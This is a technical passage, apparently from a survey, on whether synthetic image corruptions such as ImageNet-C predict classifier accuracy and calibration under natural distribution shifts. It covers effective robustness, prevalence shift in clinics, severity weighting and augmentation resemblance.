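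The error of average confidence as an estimate of accuracy equals the gap between the two, so it measures the size of the miscalibration. For the 12 networks of Guillory and colleagues, the gap averaged 9.2 and 7.5 points on the two groups of corruptions and 8.7 points on the natural sets. However, accuracy fell by 23 points on the natural sets, compared with 32 or 33 on the corruptions. The gap per point of accuracy lost was therefore 0.37 points on the natural sets and 0.23 to 0.29 on the corruptions. A corruption suite that lowered accuracy as much as the natural sets did would probably have understated the calibration error on natural shifts.

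Garg and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, with a smaller gap on ImageNet's natural sets (6.0 points) than on ImageNet-C (8.5). But they used different networks, applied temperature scaling first and did not include ImageNet-R for the full set of classes. The average gap depends heavily on which test sets are included, so neither figure is a good forecast of the gap for a particular hospital or camera.

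A user could still correct confidence with these estimates, for instance by choosing a temperature that makes average confidence equal to the estimated accuracy. How useful this is depends on how hard labels are to get. If a network is right about half the time, labelling 65 randomly chosen new images gives an estimate of its accuracy with an average error of about 5 points, the same as fitted DoC on the natural sets. On ImageNet's natural sets, the confidence version of ATC estimated accuracy about as well as 330 labelled images would. On the unfamiliar animals in Living17, it did only about as well as eight.

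## What formula-made corruptions leave out

Methods for predicting accuracy that worked on corruption suites often did worse on natural shifts, where most of them overestimated accuracy. There are several possible reasons. Corruptions change the pixels of a photograph but not the object, its pose or the mix of classes. Their designers chose the strengths, and benchmark scores average over them. Training images may also resemble the corrupted test images, which would make a network look more robust than it is. Researchers have tested these explanations mostly on accuracy, so the results don't directly show whether the explanations hold for calibration.

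### Robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts

A network that is more accurate on clean images is usually more accurate on changed ones too, so comparing raw scores on changed images mostly shows which network is better overall. Taori and colleagues correct for this with a measure called effective robustness. They took 78 ImageNet networks trained in the standard way and fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on changed images from accuracy on clean ones. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

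effective robustness = accuracy(changed) − β(accuracy(clean))

β is a straight line fitted to the accuracies after each accuracy a is converted to log(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

A network can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Suppose an ordinary network is right on 76% of clean images and 64% of changed ones, as β predicts. Training it with a special method lowers its clean accuracy to 66%, for which β predicts 52% on the changed images, but it gets 57%. Its effective robustness is 5 points, yet it is 7 points less accurate on the changed images than the ordinary network. Taori and colleagues call this difference from the ordinary network relative robustness.

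This happens with adversarial training, which trains a network on images with tiny changes chosen to fool it. One video test counts a frame as wrong if the network misclassifies any of up to 20 neighbouring frames. On that test, ResNet-50s trained this way averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness and −8.5 points of relative robustness.

On most natural sets, the straight line fitted the standard networks closely. It explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, 95% on ObjectNet and on single video frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 83% on YTBB-Robust, a set of YouTube frames whose categories match ImageNet's less well. *Accuracy on the Line* reports the same pattern on other data, including the satellite and wildlife images in WILDS, but a weaker one on Camelyon17 and on some CIFAR-10-C corruptions. ImageNet-A also departs from the pattern, because of how its collectors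 filtered the pictures.

Networks with the same clean accuracy can differ much more on corruptions. The table shows three networks from Taori and colleagues' results. CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another. AugMix blends several simple alterations of a training image, and DeepAugment passes the image through another network whose internal computations have been altered.

| Network | Accuracy, ImageNet | Average accuracy, corruptions | Effective robustness, ImageNet-V2 |
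|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 79.8% | 43.4% | −1.2 points |
| DPN-107, trained on extra images | 79.8% | 52.4% | −0.5 points |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 79.9% | 65.6% | +0.3 points |

The three networks are 22 points apart on corrupted images but 1.5 points apart on new photographs. The clean test images would have been a better guide than the corrupted ones to which network is most accurate on ImageNet-V2.

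### Which corruptions track which natural sets

Taori and colleagues also tested whether networks with high effective robustness on a given corruption have it on a given natural set. They left out the standard networks, which lie close to the line by design, and computed the correlation across the rest. The table gives some results for the corrupted images that Hendrycks and Dietterich published as saved files.

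| Corruption | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Neighbouring video frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Saturation | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Snow | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
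| Contrast | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.61 | 0.15 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

No corruption predicts robustness on every natural test set. Robustness to noise and JPEG compression correlates positively with robustness on neighbouring video frames, which also involve many tiny changes, but has almost no relation to robustness on ObjectNet. Robustness to fog and contrast has a strongly negative correlation with the same video test, probably because the adversarially trained networks do well on neighbouring frames and unusually badly on low contrast. An average over all corruptions mixes these opposite correlations.

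Results on images with altered brightness or saturation correlate most strongly with results on new photographs, but training on such images does not help with natural shifts. A network trained on images with altered saturation lost 1 point of accuracy when the test images were altered in the same way, while an ordinary network lost 12. On neighbouring video frames, they lost 18 and 19 points respectively.

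Some of the correlations also depend on how the corruptions are implemented. Taori and colleagues tested a second version of each corruption, computed without saving the images to a file. The correlation between brightness and ObjectNet fell from 0.48 to 0.11, and the one between Gaussian blur and ObjectNet fell from 0.40 to −0.07. The saved files have slight JPEG compression, and the second version also uses different code, so either could be the cause. Correlations that change this much with implementation are a poor basis for choosing a proxy for real images.

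### Two replies

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote partly in response to an early version of Taori and colleagues' study. In their experiments, larger networks, self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of an image), varied data augmentation and pre-training all helped on both ImageNet-C and real blurry photographs. They concluded that ImageNet-C is a useful proxy for real-world robustness.

Their other test sets support this less well. Two of the four approaches that worked on ImageNet-C, larger networks and augmentation, also worked on ImageNet-R. The other two helped little there. A plain ResNet-50 had an error of 63.9%, which pre-training on about ten times as many labelled images lowered only to 62.8%, and self-attention only to 63.2%.

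Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their own tests. Two networks trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10 to 11 points on ImageNet-R, but DeepAugment gave none on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. Across all the non-standard networks, robustness to corruptions correlated with robustness on ImageNet-R at 0.35. The correlation was 0.76 among networks that used methods such as augmentation rather than adversarial training or extra data. The two groups therefore disagree more about which natural test sets matter than about the facts. Distorting the texture of training images helps when the test images have unusual textures, as paintings and embroidery do, but does little for ordinary photographs from a new source.

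Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked whether a different choice of corruptions would be a better proxy for natural shifts. They started with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how far training on one protects a network against the other. Suppose a standard network keeps 40% of its clean accuracy under Gaussian noise, a network trained on Gaussian noise keeps 80%, and one trained on speckle noise keeps 70%. Training on speckle noise then gives 30 of the 40 points gained by training on Gaussian noise itself, a ratio of 0.75. If the same calculation with the two noises swapped gives 0.65, their overlap is the average, 0.70.

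They used these overlaps to sort the corruptions into six categories, most of which a person would recognise: changes of position, blurs, changes in lighting, fine-grained damage, colour distortions and a mixed group. They then drew 1,000 random selections of each type and measured, across 21 networks, how well the accuracy lost on a selection correlates with the accuracy lost on a natural set. The last row gives the range for two existing suites, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-P counts how often predictions change between slightly altered copies of an image.

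| Selection | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 categories, 3 corruptions each | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 6 categories, 1 corruption each | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 6 categories, 3 corruptions each | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Existing suites | 0.56–0.64 | 0.44–0.57 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.51–0.64 | 0.65–0.70 |

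Covering more categories, weighting them equally and including more corruptions all raised the correlation. The improvement over the existing suites was large for renditions and sketches. For ImageNet-V2 the existing suites were clearly better, and Laugros and colleagues do not know why.

These correlations are much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, but the two sets are not directly comparable because Laugros and colleagues used the raw loss of accuracy, without subtracting the loss that clean accuracy predicts. They say that their networks have comparable clean accuracies, yet the list runs from a ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 pre-trained on Instagram pictures, which have ImageNet accuracies of 69.8% and 84.2% in Taori and colleagues' table. Part of each correlation may therefore only reflect that better networks lose less accuracy under all shifts. With 21 networks, the 95% interval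 around a correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0.47 to 0.89, so the small differences between types of selection are uncertain.

### Why an accuracy result does not settle calibration

Two copies of a network that differ only in temperature would count as the same network in every comparison above, even if one were well calibrated and the other badly overconfident.

A linear fit on clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, but Pinto and colleagues and Abe and colleagues found that ECE on clean images was a much weaker guide to ECE on shifted ones.

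Accuracy affects calibration, because a network whose accuracy falls while its confidence stays the same becomes overconfident by the amount of the fall. Each explanation for why corruptions are misleading tests of accuracy could therefore also apply to calibration, but that would need separate evidence.

### The object, its pose and the camera

Hendrycks and colleagues built two datasets that separate the possible causes of a natural shift. In one, made of shopfront photographs from Google Street View, they changed one attribute at a time and kept the others as they were in training. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% on images like its training images. The rate was 28.6% with an older camera system, 27.7% and 28.3% on photographs from two earlier years, and 56.7% on photographs from France. The French shops differ in architecture and design, which no corruption imitates.

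The other dataset contains pictures of clothing and is scored by mean average precision, where higher is better. The score was 77.6% on ordinary test images, 39.4% on items that appear small in the picture and 41.2% on items largely hidden by other things. Hendrycks and colleagues tried larger networks, pre-training and several kinds of augmentation, but none raised the scores on the shifted sets by much more than the improvement on ordinary images would explain.

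These results support the idea that corruptions leave out the most harmful changes, at least for accuracy. They also suggest that a new camera by itself can be nearly harmless, although this was a single comparison between two camera systems belonging to the same company. A change in how tissue is stained, as in Camelyon17, may have a much larger effect.

Some changes to the scene harm calibration more than others. In the earlier comparisons, a plain network became only slightly more overconfident when wildlife cameras were in new places, but average confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of animal. A corruption suite never contains a new kind of animal or a French shopfront, because it only alters the original test photographs.

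### A change in how common each class is

A corruption suite never contains a prevalence shift, in which the classes become more or less common but look the same. Prevalence shifts are routine in medicine. Developers often train a model on a collection with many ill patients, and a screening clinic then uses it on a population where few people are ill.

A hypothetical classifier answers "ill" or "healthy", always with a confidence of 0.8. It correctly classifies 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. Its developers tested it on 1,000 patients, half of them ill, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 patients, 10% of them ill.

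| | Half the patients are ill | 10% of the patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
| "Ill" answers: truly ill / healthy | 400 / 100 | 80 / 180 |
| Share of "ill" answers that are right | 80% | 31% |
| "Healthy" answers: truly healthy / ill | 400 / 100 | 720 / 20 |
| Share of "healthy" answers that are right | 80% | 97% |
| Share of all answers that are right | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |

In the clinic, when the classifier answers "ill" with confidence 0.8, it is right only 31% of the time because there are many more healthy patients for it to misclassify. The images of ill and healthy patients have not changed.

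The usual metrics do not detect this. Every answer has a confidence of 0.8 and 80% of them are right, so both ECE and signed ECE are zero before and after the shift. The overconfident "ill" answers and the underconfident "healthy" answers fall into the same bin, where their calibration gaps cancel. Binning by predicted class as well as confidence would give a gap of 0.49 for "ill" and 0.17 for "healthy", with a weighted average of 0.26.

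If the clinic knows how common the disease is among its patients, it can correct the probabilities without labelling any images. It converts the probability to odds and multiplies them by the ratio between the new and the old odds of being ill:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds) = (0.8 / 0.2) × ((0.1 / 0.9) / (0.5 / 0.5)) = 0.44

Odds of 0.44 correspond to a probability of 0.44 / 1.44 = 0.31, which matches the table. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because it raises or lowers confidence in both answers together, whereas here confidence has to fall for one and rise for the other. The correction is only valid if ill patients at the clinic look like the ill patients in the developers' data. If the clinic sees mostly early cases, the classifier will detect a smaller share of them and the corrected probabilities will be wrong.

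In real data, the class mix often changes together with the images. Corruption suites leave out this prevalence shift, which can matter greatly in some clinics and little in others. For the Indian retinal photographs, it was a small part of the problem.

### Strengths and averages

Most scores on a corruption suite are averages over strengths that the designers chose. If one method is better calibrated on mild corruptions and another on severe ones, which method scores better depends on the weight given to each strength. On CIFAR-10-C, for example, the ordinary ensemble is better calibrated at strengths 1 and 3, and SWAG is better calibrated at strength 5. The table shows weighted averages of the absolute values of their signed ECEs at these strengths (0.047, 0.031 and 0.012 for SWAG, and 0.003, 0.027 and 0.075 for the ensemble) under three sets of weights.

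| Weight on strengths 1, 3 and 5 | SWAG | Ensemble | Better calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.030 | 0.035 | SWAG |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.035 | 0.025 | Ensemble |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 0.025 | 0.046 | SWAG |

Each set of weights is defensible, and nothing about the networks makes one set better than another. The choice should depend on how severe the changes are likely to be where the networks are used, which the suite's designers cannot know. Here, the weights that favour mild corruptions would have given the same winner as the three natural image tasks in WILDS, where the ensemble was clearly better calibrated. That is one example, and a clinic with badly degraded images might find the opposite.

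Publishing the results at each strength avoids the problem. A user who can roughly predict the drop in accuracy can then look at the strength that causes a similar drop. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the earlier comparisons suggest that confidence may still behave differently on natural images of equal difficulty.

### Training images that resemble the corruptions

Researchers who train networks on altered images usually leave out the exact corruptions used in the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution is not enough. In one experiment, they trained networks on blends of several shifted copies of the same picture and tested them on motion blur. The training images contained no motion blur, but the blends look much like it. These networks did far better on the test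 than one trained on clean images, while networks trained on altered colours did no better.

They measured the resemblance in three steps:

1. Apply an alteration to a fixed set of pictures, and record how much it changes the features in the last hidden layer of a network trained on ordinary images. The average change represents the alteration.
2. Draw 100,000 random alterations from a training method, and represent each one in this way.
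3. Find the one closest to the average of the test corruption. Its distance to that average is the distance between the training method and the corruption.

The measure uses the closest example because a network needs only a few close examples to do well on a corruption. A network trained on a mixture of two corruptions kept a low error on one of them until its share of the training images had fallen almost to zero.

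They then compared 512 training methods, each using a different subset of nine simple alterations. The rank correlation between a method's distance from a corruption and its error on that corruption was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, though not for brightness.

If resemblance explains part of the gains on ImageNet-C, those gains should shrink on corruptions of a different kind. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They chose strengths at which an ordinary network had about the same average error as on ImageNet-C, and they fixed this procedure before seeing how the augmentation methods performed. These methods included Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square patch of each training image, and AutoAugment, which searches automatically for useful combinations of simple alterations.

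| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian lowered the error on ImageNet-C by 8.8 points but on the dissimilar corruptions by only 1.1 points. It beat AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C and did slightly worse than AutoAugment on the dissimilar corruptions, so the ranking reversed between two sets of synthetic images. Broader augmentation methods kept more of their advantage on the dissimilar corruptions. Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not consistently do worse on them, so these corruptions are probably not just harder.

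Which corruptions a suite includes can matter as much as how strong they are. Without two of the ten new corruptions (a kind of noise and a checkerboard pattern), the error would have been 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 57.4% for standard training.

Mintun et al. suggest that resemblance between synthetic corruptions and natural shifts could also explain why Hendrycks et al. and Taori et al. reached different conclusions. ImageNet-C includes blur that looks like real blur, but nothing that looks like a new viewpoint. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it remains a hypothesis because Mintun et al. did not measure the distance between the corruptions and the natural datasets.

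Calibration methods face the same risk. Tomani and colleagues fitted calibrators on images with Gaussian noise and tested them on a suite that includes several kinds of noise, which may have inflated the method's results.

### What web-scale training data already contain

Training sets of hundreds of millions of internet pictures probably include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs, as well as many of the images that researchers treat as natural shifts. For example, ImageNet's creators told annotators to exclude paintings and drawings, so artistic renditions are new to a network trained only on ImageNet, but they are common on Instagram.

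Adding a billion Instagram pictures to the training of a ResNeXt-101 helped much more on some tests than on others. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the extra pictures cut its error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. Taori and colleagues report that its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 60.8% on corruptions and from 79.3% to 82.7% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 rose by only about 2 points. The gain was by far the largest on renditions, which ImageNet excluded but Instagram did not. The number of extra pictures alone cannot explain this, because Taori and colleagues also found that several networks trained on other large collections had little or no effective robustness on ImageNet-R.

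Familiarity with common corruptions may not be the main reason the Instagram network does well on ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues found that its error was 38.1% there and 39.2% on their dissimilar corruptions, which include patterns few people would post. If it had learned only to cope with the blur and compression common on the internet, its error on the unusual patterns should have been much higher.

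This makes some calibration comparisons hard to interpret, including the earlier ones with CLIP. A fairer test would measure ECE on both corruptions and natural shifts for networks with the same architecture but different training datasets. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pre-trained on different amounts of data, but made this comparison only on ordinary ImageNet photographs.
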